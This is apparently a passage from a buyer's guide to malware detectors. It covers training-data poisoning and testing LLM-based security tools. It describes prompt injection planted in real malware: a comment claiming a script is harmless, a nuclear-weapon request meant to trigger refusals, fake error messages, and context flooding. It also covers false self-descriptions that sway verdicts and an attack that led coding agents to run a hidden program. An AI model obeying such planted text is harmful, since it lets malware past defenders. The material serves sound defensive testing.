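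Getting harmless files labelled as malware was much easier than the reverse. The team's changes to 30 harmless files raised the average number of VirusTotal engines flagging them from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual cut-offs. A vendor that relies on VirusTotal therefore has more reason to worry about planted false alarms than about malware labelled harmless.

The risk is greater when all the labels come from one engine. Yang and colleagues reversed the verdicts of individual engines on 83% to 99% of malicious files, depending on the engine. Poisoning is also easier than evading a finished detector in one respect, because the poisoned files don't have to run. Broken files, which count as failures in an evasion test, can still corrupt a model.

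### Known and alleged incidents

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small file utility as malware. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, although Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, explain that someone had attacked the company's automated systems a day earlier with hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors use to recognise malware.

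The attacker had sent the files to VirusTotal through Tor. About 2,000 junk files followed, starting in late April. Many vendors flagged the files and passed them on, and two of the files ended up in a test set at AV-TEST. This was a real attack on a vendor's data, but it exploited the software that writes signatures, so it is not evidence that anyone had corrupted a learned model.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts by spammers to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts worked.

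The incident usually called the "VirusTotal poisoning" is less clear. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone used a code-rewriting tool to make many variants of one ransomware program. An earlier account, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the discovery to Christiaan Beek's team at McAfee. It says that several vendors classified the variants as ransomware, although most would not run, and that the variants poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models. The vendors clearly accepted the files, but neither account measures the effect on any model, so damage to their detectors is only suspected.

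In the best-known accusation, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters in August 2015 that the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) gives their account of one technique, in which engineers added bad code to a common program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would flag the genuine program too. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

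Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it was also harmed in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal.

Kaspersky had openly run a related experiment in 2010 to show that vendors copied each other's verdicts. According to Reuters, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2015), as many as 14 companies flagged ten harmless files within a week and a half because Kaspersky had supposedly detected them. Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, said it had run a similar test with two slightly modified clean files, and that half of the antivirus products were flagging them a week later.

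These experiments show that the alleged method could have worked, but not that Kaspersky used it in secret. The Reuters report gave few specifics, such as which files the company had targeted, according to *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products*. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* adds that Microsoft and AVG had noticed a campaign to create false positives but had never named a culprit.

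### Six checks and what they miss

**Provenance records.** The vendor records who supplied each file, when it arrived and where its label came from. If the vendor later discovers an attack, it can remove everything from the same source and retrain the model. After the 2013 attacks, Microsoft wanted companies that share samples to state where each sample came from. Provenance records do not stop an attack by themselves, and they are less useful when a file has passed through several companies.

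**Limits on any one source.** Bursztein recommends capping how much training data a small group of users can supply. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the data, an attacker needs at least ten accounts to reach 1%. But the five TikTok copies made up only 0.015% of the data, so one account could have supplied them all. The vendor should also limit the number of near-identical files. When Yang and colleagues used five copies per target instead of 100, their success rate fell from 92% to 56%, so a limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

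**Delayed or independent labels.** Waiting gives antivirus engines time to correct labelling errors, whether accidental or caused by an attacker. It may not help when a harmless file contains a piece of known malware, because the engines may keep detecting that piece. Running the file in a sandbox provides a label that does not depend on other vendors. The vendor can also look for files whose labels differ from those of their closest neighbours, although Lan and colleagues found that this kind of filtering can reduce the model's accuracy unacceptably. None of these methods stops Severi and colleagues' backdoor, because the poisoned files are correctly labelled.

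**Comparison with the previous model.** The vendor runs the old and new models on the same traffic and investigates files that they classify differently. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related method, which rejects training samples that make the model less accurate. That method would probably have missed the poison in Košťál and Jureček's experiment, because the poison left the F1 score unchanged. Comparing models can also miss a slow attack, since the previous model may already be slightly poisoned. Analysts should examine individual changes as well as totals, because one newly flagged program will not noticeably change the false-positive rate.

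**Trigger searches.** Software can look for groups of training files that share an unusual pattern. Severi and colleagues tried three such methods on their own backdoors. When the trigger used unusual combinations of values, the best method found all 6,000 poisoned files but also discarded about 11,000 harmless ones. It found only 204 when the trigger imitated combinations common in harmless software. However, that trigger was much weaker, and the model still detected 83% of the malware carrying it. Yang and colleagues tried six defences against their attack on chosen files, including one of the methods Severi's team had tested. The attack's average success rate stayed above 80% against each of them.

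**A clean held-out set.** The vendor keeps a set of files that outsiders cannot influence, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset", and releases a new model only if the model classifies them correctly. The set should include altered malware, since the effect of Košťál and Jureček's poisoning showed up only in tests on such files. It can't reveal a backdoor unless one of its files contains the trigger, and it protects a harmless program from targeted false alarms only if that program is in the set. Microsoft's safeguards in 2013 included large collections of clean files, yet the false detection of the printer installer still reached customers.

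### What a buyer can ask for

Buyers rarely see training data, and a vendor has good reasons to keep it private. The vendor can still describe its checks and share the results.

| Check | What to ask the vendor |
|---|---|
| Provenance records | What share of the training files comes from public uploads? How quickly can you remove one source and retrain? |
| Limits on sources | How much can one account or partner supply, and how many near-identical files do you accept? |
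| Labels | What share of the labels rests only on other vendors' verdicts, and how long do you wait before using them? |
| Comparison of models | How many verdicts changed in the last update, and who reviewed them? |
| Trigger searches | Which methods do you use, and what kinds of trigger have they found in tests? |
| Held-out set | Where do the files come from, who can change them, and do they include altered malware? |

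Some methods search the finished model for signs of poisoning. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), these methods need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A buyer normally lacks that access, so the vendor or an independent tester who has it would have to do the search.

The buyer can also ask the vendor to run a drill, in which one team adds a few hundred harmless files with a secret trigger to an isolated copy of the training system without telling the team that runs the checks. The vendor then reports how many of the planted files each check caught and whether the resulting model classifies malware containing the trigger as harmless. The files must never reach a public feed, where other vendors might train on them.

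A buyer can check for some poisoning without the vendor's help by keeping a collection of its own harmless programs and scanning it with each new version of the product. This can expose a planted false alarm on software the buyer depends on, but not a backdoor, because the buyer does not know the trigger.

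## Testing security tools built on language models

A language model can do more of an analyst's work than a detector that only returns a score, but an attacker can influence the model with ordinary sentences. A buyer therefore needs to test whether the tool helps analysts and whether text planted in a malicious file, log or code library can mislead the tool.

### What the tools do

Many security analysts use language models to explain commands and rewrite text. Singh and colleagues studied 45 analysts in one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned what a command did and 22% concerned writing or editing, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Banstola and colleagues note that the analysts made the decisions themselves.

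Other tools do more of the investigation. Some turn a question into database queries and search the logs, while others read code. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes an agent that reconstructs a program's code and works out what it does. The agent assigned one file to a known malware family because of the file's behaviour, although the file names and paths differed from those of an earlier sample. Some tools also give a verdict. Coding agents that review software for security holes can run commands on the computer they work on.

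An error does more damage the more the tool is allowed to do. An analyst may notice a bad summary, but a wrong verdict can close an alert without anyone reading it. An agent that runs commands can accidentally execute the malware it is analyzing.

### How evidence and instructions come to share one input

A typical malware-analysis tool builds the model's input like this:

1. The developer writes standing instructions, such as "decide whether this file is malicious and explain why".
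2. An analyst adds a question, or an alert starts the analysis automatically.
3. Software extracts readable material from the file, including comments, text strings, names and descriptive fields. Most programs are too large to send whole.
4. The tool joins the instructions, the question and the extracted material into one sequence of text.
5. The model writes its answer on the basis of the whole sequence.
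6. If the model asks for a log search or runs a command, the tool adds the result to the same sequence, and the model continues from there.

The attacker wrote much of what enters at step 3 and may have written some of what enters at step 6, since logs record user names, web requests and error messages that outsiders can choose. The developer can put markers around this material to label it as evidence. The markers make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

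An attacker doesn't need to know the developer's instructions or have access to the model. Planted text has no effect on how the malware runs, so adding it to a script is much easier than altering a file to evade a classifier.

### Exams and simulated investigations

The best-known test for these models is CyberSOCEval, which Meta and CrowdStrike released in 2025. According to Cyber Security News, it has 609 questions about malware and 588 about threat intelligence. The malware questions come with a sandbox's record of what a program did. The first models tested answered about 15% to 28% of the malware questions and 43% to 53% of the threat intelligence questions correctly. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) reports that the models were given the threat reports only as images for the threat intelligence scores, and that these scores rose by five to ten percentage points when the models received the text.

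The malware scores look worse partly because a question can have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it chooses exactly the right set. A model that judges each of five options correctly 75% of the time, independently, will get the whole set right only about 24% of the time (0.75^5).

*CT0* (2026) reports results from October 2026 on 478 of the malware questions. Its specialised security models scored between 17.2% and 25.7%, and an open model, Qwen, scored 20.3%. These scores are no better than those of 2025, but most of the setups were built for speed and answered in about a second, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

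*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find the evidence for itself. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, collected 57 tables of its security logs, and drew a graph connecting each alert with the accounts, addresses and files that appear in it. Each question starts from one alert and asks for a detail connected with another, so the agent must query the database to follow a chain of evidence. The test set has 589 questions.

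A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit:

reward = Σ 0.4^*k*, summed over the intermediate findings that the answer contains

Here *k* is the number of steps between the finding and the correct answer. An agent that stops one step short earns at least 0.4, and one that also names the preceding finding earns 0.56. This partial credit can raise the average reward above the share of questions answered correctly. An average of 0.606 could mean that an agent answered half the questions correctly and earned about 0.21 on each of the others.

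Claude Opus 4.5 achieved that score of 0.606, the best in the version of the paper for a 2026 conference. Its scores on the different attacks ranged from 0.491 to 0.825. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.293. In October 2025, SC Media had reported a best score of 56.2%, for GPT-5. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.3% for prompting techniques that included self-review and repeated attempts, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Developers have since released newer models, so a buyer should ask for results on the model the product uses.

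### Why the scores disagree

*CyberSOCEval* and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) both test malware analysis. In the first, models had only a report and a list of options, and the top score was about 28%. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the top score, 80.51% on a group of medium and hard tasks, with an agent that could examine the evidence using security tools. The tests were also marked differently, but a vendor could quote either figure as its model's "accuracy at malware analysis".

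Exams also leave out much of an analyst's work. As *CyberThreat-Eval* points out, analysts rarely receive tasks as multiple-choice questions. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* calls realistic simulations a large improvement on exams, though still far from the daily chaos of a real SOC. In a simulation, the agent can usually rely on an attack having taken place and on the logs containing the answer, whereas in a live case the alert may be false, the relevant log may be missing, and no one knows the correct answer in advance.

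Agents seem to do best when something has already pointed them to the evidence. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated break-ins. The agents reliably found the problems that alerts had flagged, but struggled to look for others and to remove everything the attacker had left behind. Three language models graded the results against 280 checkpoints written by experts, so some scores may reflect the graders' errors.

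In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026), agents had to find attacks through an open-ended search. The best model met the passing standard on five of 13 attack tactics, and the other four models met it on none. The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells an AI system for security operations centers and has an interest in showing that a model alone isn't enough. Simbian told SecurityBrief US that its own system reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks. An accuracy figure like this means little without the share of alerts that were harmless.

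An agent can reach the right verdict without investigating, by repeating the alert. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tries to detect this. It has 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents, and it assumes that no attack took place unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert. *DiagChain* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for still scoring only the final answer or report. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* includes harmless activity as well as attacks and scores the decision to dismiss or escalate each alert, which is closer to what a buyer of a triage tool wants to know.

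A buyer can run a similar test on its own closed cases. The cases should date from after the model's training data ends, and the tool must not see the analysts' notes. Because analysts make mistakes too, two people should review every case where the tool disagrees with the original verdict. The buyer should report attacks the tool dismissed separately from harmless alerts it escalated, and check whether the tool found the evidence for each correct verdict.

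### Analysts with and without an assistant

A tool may slow analysts down even if it scores well when tested alone, or help them despite a mediocre score. The direct way to measure its effect is to give it to randomly chosen analysts and compare them with the rest. Most such trials so far have involved companies that sell the tools.

Microsoft tested its Security Copilot on 149 novices in 2023. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* reports that those with the assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate, and that the largest gain in speed (46.2%) was on summarising incidents. Those participants knew they were using Microsoft's product, which may have affected their effort. Novices also have more to gain from an assistant than experienced analysts do.

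Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, ran a trial of the company's agent for emails that employees report as phishing. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and their verdict accuracy improved by 77%. If this means a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, analysts without the agent were right at most about 56% of the time, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A buyer whose analysts already do better than that can't expect the same gain in accuracy.

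The agent also moved likely phishing to the front of the queue, which accounted for part of the increase in speed. This is valuable when a team can't read every reported email. A team that does read them all will find the same number of malicious emails in any order, but will find them sooner with the likely phishing first.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an assistant from the vendor Dropzone AI. Analysts who used it completed investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants and that experts had written the reference answers. Dropzone supported the project, but the Alliance analysed the data and said the company had no influence on the findings.

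Assistants helped in all three trials, and random assignment makes this fairly good evidence for the tasks tested. It is weaker evidence about daily work, because analysts in a short trial have not had months to get used to a tool that is usually right.

Results are more mixed in research without an obvious sales interest. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and a model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a case in which a SOC introduced a tool that explained a model's decisions. Analysts made little use of it, and their accuracy did not improve.

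A buyer's own trial should count the time analysts spend checking the tool's work. It should also include some cases where the tool is wrong, especially where it calls an attack harmless, to see how often the analysts notice.

### Text planted in real malware

None of these measurements shows how a tool behaves when an attacker writes text addressed to it. Malware authors have tried this since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes four malware families that Cisco Talos found with its own toolkit for tracking such malware. Talos collected 84 samples between January 2025 and July 2026.

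The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the script as doing only harmless mathematics, but the code contains no such mathematics. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors, who had evidently copied it.

By copying the comment, criminals show that they think it might work. Talos tested whether it does, and the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate applies to the most successful techniques in Talos's own setup, and a different model, set of instructions or definition of success would change it. It is not the share of such malware that gets past commercial products.

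Even so, a 35% attack success rate would be a serious weakness in a tool that works alone. If each attempt were independent of the others, an attacker who sent five versions of a file would get at least one past the tool about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5).

Some attackers try to stop the tool from working. Many models refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that exploits this, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The security company ESET, which publishes WeLiveSecurity, concluded that the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

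That is a reasonable conclusion, since the comment has no other use. But the comment is evidence only of what the group intended, not that the target used an AI scanner or that any scanner refused to read the file.

A macOS program linked to North Korea has a similar aim. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SentinelLabs, the research arm of SentinelOne, found 38 fake system messages in it. They imitate an analysis tool's messages and report errors such as a full disk or an expired session, apparently so that an AI agent analysing the program will give up. Earlier malware of this kind had only one such block of text. The program steals browser data and passwords.

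Attackers can also try to use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. WeLiveSecurity describes a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part. A tool that cuts off long files at a fixed length would never pass that part to the model. In a separate campaign against users of the Python programming language, packages contained instructions for any model that read them to report them as clean.

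Some attempts to manipulate a model with planted text fail. In 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware sample containing text instructing AI systems to disregard their instructions. The model that read the text detected this and did not comply.

### A false explanation works better than an order

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared direct orders with a subtler method. They left the code of malicious Windows programs unchanged but added a small section of text that falsely described each program as legitimate software and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. They then gave extracts from the files to three models, which could rate each file harmless, suspicious, malicious or unknown.

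Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the 50 programs malicious. Direct orders to call them harmless changed none of those verdicts to harmless. The table shows how the three models rated the same 35 programs with the false explanation.

| Model | Harmless | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

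GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harmless verdicts as failures. But a SOC that first investigates files rated malicious may not reach those rated suspicious for hours. Both models also became slightly less confident about the files they still rated malicious.

The table overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro, because the team chose the 35 programs using Gemini's original verdicts. The team's comparison of confidence scores includes nine programs that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both before and after the change. The false explanation could therefore have lowered the model's rating of at most 16 programs, not 25. Testers should compare each model with its own verdicts on the unaltered files.

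The explanation also has to fit the program. It fitted less well for a set of 40 malicious Linux files. Gemini rated 16 of them harmless, while the other two models rated almost all of them malicious.

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because the model has to be able to read it. That is true of copied phrases like the FRUITSHELL comment, which a simple search can find. A plausible product description is much harder to detect because legitimate software contains such descriptions too.

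### Agents that run what they should inspect

In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that planted text can make a coding agent run a hidden program, not just change its verdict. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack, which the institute calls Friendly Fire. The researchers added misleading files to a copy of an open-source library and asked the agent to test the library's security. The files made the hidden program look like a normal part of the review, and the agent ran it. A real attacker could have taken control of the computer this way.

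The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in modes where a second AI model approves commands it considers safe and asks the user only about the others. The researchers designed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 reported that the planted files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 reported that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. A tester should therefore record what the agent does, because it can report a warning and still act unsafely. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, neither found it.

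Claude Code had done better against a more obvious attack. The maintainer of another open-source project had added an instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. Together with the results of *ALIBI*, this suggests that testing a tool only with obvious instructions will make it look safer than it is.

Error reports can carry hostile text too. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how researchers at the company Tenet put instructions in fake error reports, which coding agents read while looking for the fault. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This is stronger evidence than the malware cases that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, though researchers carried out this one, not criminals.

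The AI Now Institute concludes that developers can't fix the problem in the models, and that organisations should not let agents that can run code or reach critical systems read untrusted material. The attack is good evidence for limiting what agents can do, but it can't show whether defenders would be safer without such agents, because it doesn't measure how many security holes they find.

### A test protocol for planted text

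The test compares the tool's behaviour on the same samples with and without hostile text. AMTSO's guidelines for products that protect other agents use a similar comparison, but here the security tool is itself the target. A tester who has the vendor's permission can proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 100 malicious and 100 harmless samples of the kinds the tool reads in use, such as scripts, programs, emails and logs.
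2. Make three versions of each: the original, one with neutral text, and one with hostile text of the same length in the same place. Check that altered malware still works.
3. Include text with each of four aims: a harmless verdict, a refusal, a cut-off file and a harmful action. Use plausible explanations as well as direct orders.
4. Run the tool on an isolated copy of the system, with fake passwords and fake customer data. Record the version of the model and the settings.
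5. Run every version at least five times, in random order, and clear the tool's memory between runs.
6. Record the verdict, its severity and confidence, whether the tool read the whole sample, every command or query it issued, and what happened to the alert.
7. Let a skilled tester study the failures and try again, up to a fixed number of attempts per sample.

The version with neutral text shows whether any added material would have had the same effect. *ALIBI*, for example, reports that Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 programs it had detected before the change, but attributes this to the altered file structure rather than the meaning of the text.

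*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) recommends labelling each attack by its intended effect rather than its wording, since a model may respond the same way to many phrasings. The labels also record where the attack text sits, how the attacker hides it and how it reaches the model. They make it easier to notice that a test has, for example, 50 rewordings of one attack but no attack that arrives through a log.

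The harmless samples should include some that mention AI for legitimate reasons, such as a chatbot manual or an article about prompt injection. Otherwise, a tool could pass the test by flagging every file that addresses a language model.

The table shows invented results for 100 malicious samples, with five runs of each version.

| Outcome | Original | Neutral text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
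| Malicious verdict | 440 | 435 | 330 |
| Suspicious verdict | 35 | 38 | 70 |
| Harmless verdict | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Refusal or error | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| No verdict because the file was cut off | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the runs with hostile text, the share of malicious verdicts fell from 88% to 66%, and the neutral text accounts for only one percentage point of that drop. A vendor could still report that only 9% of these runs ended in a harmless verdict. If the product closes an alert whenever the model gives no verdict, the malware gets through in 100 of the 500 runs, or 20%.

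*MARS* (2026), a study of language models that analyse malware, counts errors and "unknown" answers as incorrect when it calculates accuracy, and as failures to raise an alert. Leaving them out would raise the score of a tool that refused difficult cases. Cisco Talos similarly included failures in the cost when it compared models for SOC work. It allowed a limited number of retries after a refusal or an invalid answer, and divided the cost of all attempts by the number of usable results.

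Harmful actions should be counted separately from wrong verdicts, because an agent can run a hostile program and still give the correct verdict. These actions include running the sample outside the test area, sending data to an outside address, changing a detection rule and closing an unrelated alert. In the 3/*n* rule, *n* should be the number of samples rather than the number of runs, because repeated runs of one sample are not independent tests. A tool that takes no harmful action on 100 samples could still take one on about 3% of similar samples, which may be too many for an agent with administrator rights.

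### Treating sample text as evidence

Talos and SentinelLabs both advise developers to treat everything in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The easiest first step is to tell the model this. Choi and colleagues tried it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a warning that the attacker may control the text in a file and an instruction to verify any claims in the file about itself. The number of malicious programs that the model judged harmless fell from 29 of the 35 to 15. No verdict changed to harmless, so the additions clearly helped, but the model still missed 43% of the malware.

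Ordinary software can check some of the claims in a file before the model sees them. If a file names a well-known company as its maker, the tool can verify the digital signature and give the model the result. This is more reliable than putting a warning about false claims in the model's prompt, because an attacker can't produce a valid signature just by mentioning one in the file's text. But much legitimate software has no signature, and no simple check can determine whether a program has a good reason to record keystrokes.

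In *MARS*, the model makes specific claims about a file, and fixed rules turn those claims into a score. An order to "report this file as clean" has less effect because the model does not give the final verdict. A false explanation could still lead the model to make wrong claims.

More sceptical instructions may raise the false-positive rate on harmless software with an accurate self-description. Choi and colleagues did not test harmless programs, so a buyer should measure this rate before accepting such a fix.

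### Escalating refusals and unread files

If the model refuses to analyse a file, the tool should never treat the file as harmless. It can send the file to a sandbox or an analyst instead. It can do the same when it has not read the whole file or when an agent stops because of an error. Under this rule, GuardBreaker's comment would lead to further checks on the script it was meant to protect.

The rule also lets attackers overload analysts with refusals. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 files a day and refuses one in 1,000, which leaves an analyst ten to check. An attacker who sends 5,000 files designed to cause refusals would give the team far more work than usual, and might hide a real attack among those files. Grouping similar files and sending them to the sandbox first would reduce the load.

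Developers can also reduce refusals. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to adjust a model's safety restrictions for their work. A model that accepts more security work will refuse fewer ordinary malware samples, but it will be no better at recognising a false explanation. Someone inside the organisation could also use it for work the restrictions were meant to prevent.

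### Keeping other detectors

Signatures, static models and sandboxes don't follow written instructions, so text that misleads a language model may have no effect on them. Apple's built-in antivirus, for example, flagged the macOS program with a signature, regardless of how an AI tool might have responded to the 38 fake messages. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), Juraj Janosik, head of AI at ESET, says such layers may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

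These detectors have their own weaknesses, as the ten programs that got past Windows Defender show. They also help only if the language model can't overrule them. A vendor could let the model raise an alert's severity but never lower it, which would stop planted text from closing a correct alert. But many SOCs buy a language-model tool mainly to close false alarms, and under this rule it couldn't close any. A compromise is to let the model close only low-severity alerts about less important systems, and to have analysts check a random sample of what it closes.

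### Restricting what the tool can do

An agent that can only read files and write a report can't run a hostile program. An agent that has to run code can work on a temporary machine with no passwords, no access to the internal network and no connection to the internet. Restricting an agent in these ways limits the damage without depending on the model's judgement, so it is the strongest protection against attacks like Friendly Fire.

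Isolation can fail too. The AI Now Institute points to two flaws that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox, although Friendly Fire did not use them. Read-only access also leaves some risk, because a tool that can read customer records and send web requests could leak those records. Restrictions also do not prevent the tool from giving a wrong verdict, which may be enough for the attacker.

Vendors often require human approval for risky actions. The AI Now Institute doubts that this helps much, because people who must approve a long series of requests stop reading them carefully. Bono's trial offers some evidence against this, since analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that activity was malicious. But attackers usually plant text to get a harmless verdict or a routine-looking command, so a trial of the approval step should include both and count how many the analysts approve.

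## What evidence to ask of a vendor, and what law and standards require

Few buyers have the time, access and skill to run all the tests described above, so much of their evidence must come from the vendor. No standard or law discussed below sets a minimum detection rate for a security product or names an evasion attack that the product must withstand. A buyer who wants either requirement has to put it in the contract.

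According to the law firm CMS, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in an earlier guide to buying intelligent security tools, advises a business to consider its own needs, the technology behind the product, and whether the tool would improve security overall. These questions help a business decide whether to buy such a tool at all. The list below is for judging a particular product.

### Seven things to ask for

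The European standards body ETSI supports several of these requests in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard separates requirements from recommendations, and a buyer can cite both.

1. Intended use and limits. A good answer names the file types, platforms and settings the product is meant for, and what it can't examine, such as password-protected archives. An evasive one promises protection from "known and unknown threats". ETSI requires vendors to give customers the information they need to explain a system's limits and likely failures to users.

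2. Data sources. A good answer gives the rough share of training files that came from customers, partners and public uploads, the dates they cover, and who labelled them. It also states whether the vendor will train on the buyer's own files. An evasive answer gives only a size, such as "trillions of signals a day". ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data, because they usually discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It only recommends that they share the documentation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also advises organisations to base their questions to vendors on the risks in training data and ready-made models.

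3. Results at the deployed threshold. The vendor should give the detection rate and false-positive rate for the version and settings the customer will get, with the number of files, their dates and who chose them. Vendors can avoid the question by quoting accuracy, an AUROC, or a laboratory certificate for a different configuration. ETSI's standard has no provision on detection rates.

4. Adversarial test reports. A useful report gives the attack's success rate, along with the attacker's knowledge, the permitted changes and the query limit. If nothing got through, the buyer should ask how hard the testers tried. "Our model is adversarially trained" describes a method and gives no result. ETSI requires security testing before release, and recommends independent testers and sharing the findings with customers.

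5. Update process. The vendor should explain how often the model changes, what a new version must pass before release, and whether customers can delay or reverse an update. "Always up to date" answers none of this. For a tool built on a language model, the buyer should also ask for a record of changes to the standing instructions, which can alter verdicts even when the model stays the same. ETSI recommends that developers keep such a record.

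6. Handling of reported bypasses. A good answer includes a contact address, a deadline for replying, and the history of a past bypass, with the dates of the report, the fix and an independent retest. BlackBerry could have given most of this for the Cylance bypass. A vendor might instead reply that a bypass is not a vulnerability because the software worked as designed. ETSI requires a public policy on reporting vulnerabilities but does not mention evasion, so the buyer should get written confirmation that the policy covers it.

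7. Access to logs. The buyer needs a record of every verdict, including verdicts of "harmless", with the time, the file's hash, the model version and the layer that decided. The buyer should be able to export these records and keep them for at least 90 days, long enough for the later VirusTotal checks described above. A dashboard that shows only blocked threats is no substitute, because it gives the buyer no way to look for misses.

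A small vendor may not have paid for an adversarial test. "We have not tested that" is still a useful answer, because the buyer can then run the test or choose not to rely on the claim.

### Joining the evidence to a claim

An assurance case explains why the evidence shows that a product is good enough for a particular job, which test reports alone don't do. Safety engineers developed the method for hazards such as nuclear plants. An assurance case has a claim, which must be specific enough to be false, and evidence, such as test results. It also has an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim and under what conditions. Vendors often leave out the argument. They print a claim next to a certificate, and the reader assumes that the certificate supports the claim.

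In this invented example, a company has run version 5.1 of an email attachment scanner alongside its existing scanner for three months. The company fixed the threshold before the measurements began.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects at least 97% of the malicious attachments this company receives | It flagged 985 of 1,000 | The files came from the company's own mail, and the 95% interval is 97.5% to 99.1% | Supported, with a correction |
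| It blocks at most one harmless attachment in 100,000 | It blocked none of 300,000 distinct harmless files | The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of one in 100,000 | Supported for similar files |
| Attackers cannot evade it | The same trial, a laboratory certificate and the vendor's statement that it used adversarial training | None: nobody altered malware to get past this scanner | Not supported |

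The first claim might be false because the 1,000 malicious attachments are only those that someone eventually recognised. If the scanner and everyone else missed another 50, the true detection rate was 985 out of 1,050, or about 94%. The company should therefore limit the claim to malicious attachments identified within 90 days.

No test could support the third claim as worded, because a test covers only the attacks the testers tried. Suppose the company hires a tester, who sees only the scanner's verdicts and may make up to 1,000 queries per file. The tester starts with 300 malicious files the scanner detects and modifies 24 of them so that they evade the scanner and still work. The company can claim that this attack succeeds about 8% of the time against version 5.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 12%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends partly on the other defences. If a sandbox examines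 every attachment the scanner passes, the company can test how many of the 24 the sandbox catches and add that result to the case.

### Voluntary standards and what they check

Vendors often cite five voluntary standards and guides. NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them. MITRE's ATLAS, modelled on ATT&CK, catalogues such attacks. NIST is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, has almost the same text because the UK wrote its code as the basis for an international standard.

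| Instrument | Version in late 2026 | What it contributes on detection and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 edition | Definitions of attacks, with no test to pass |
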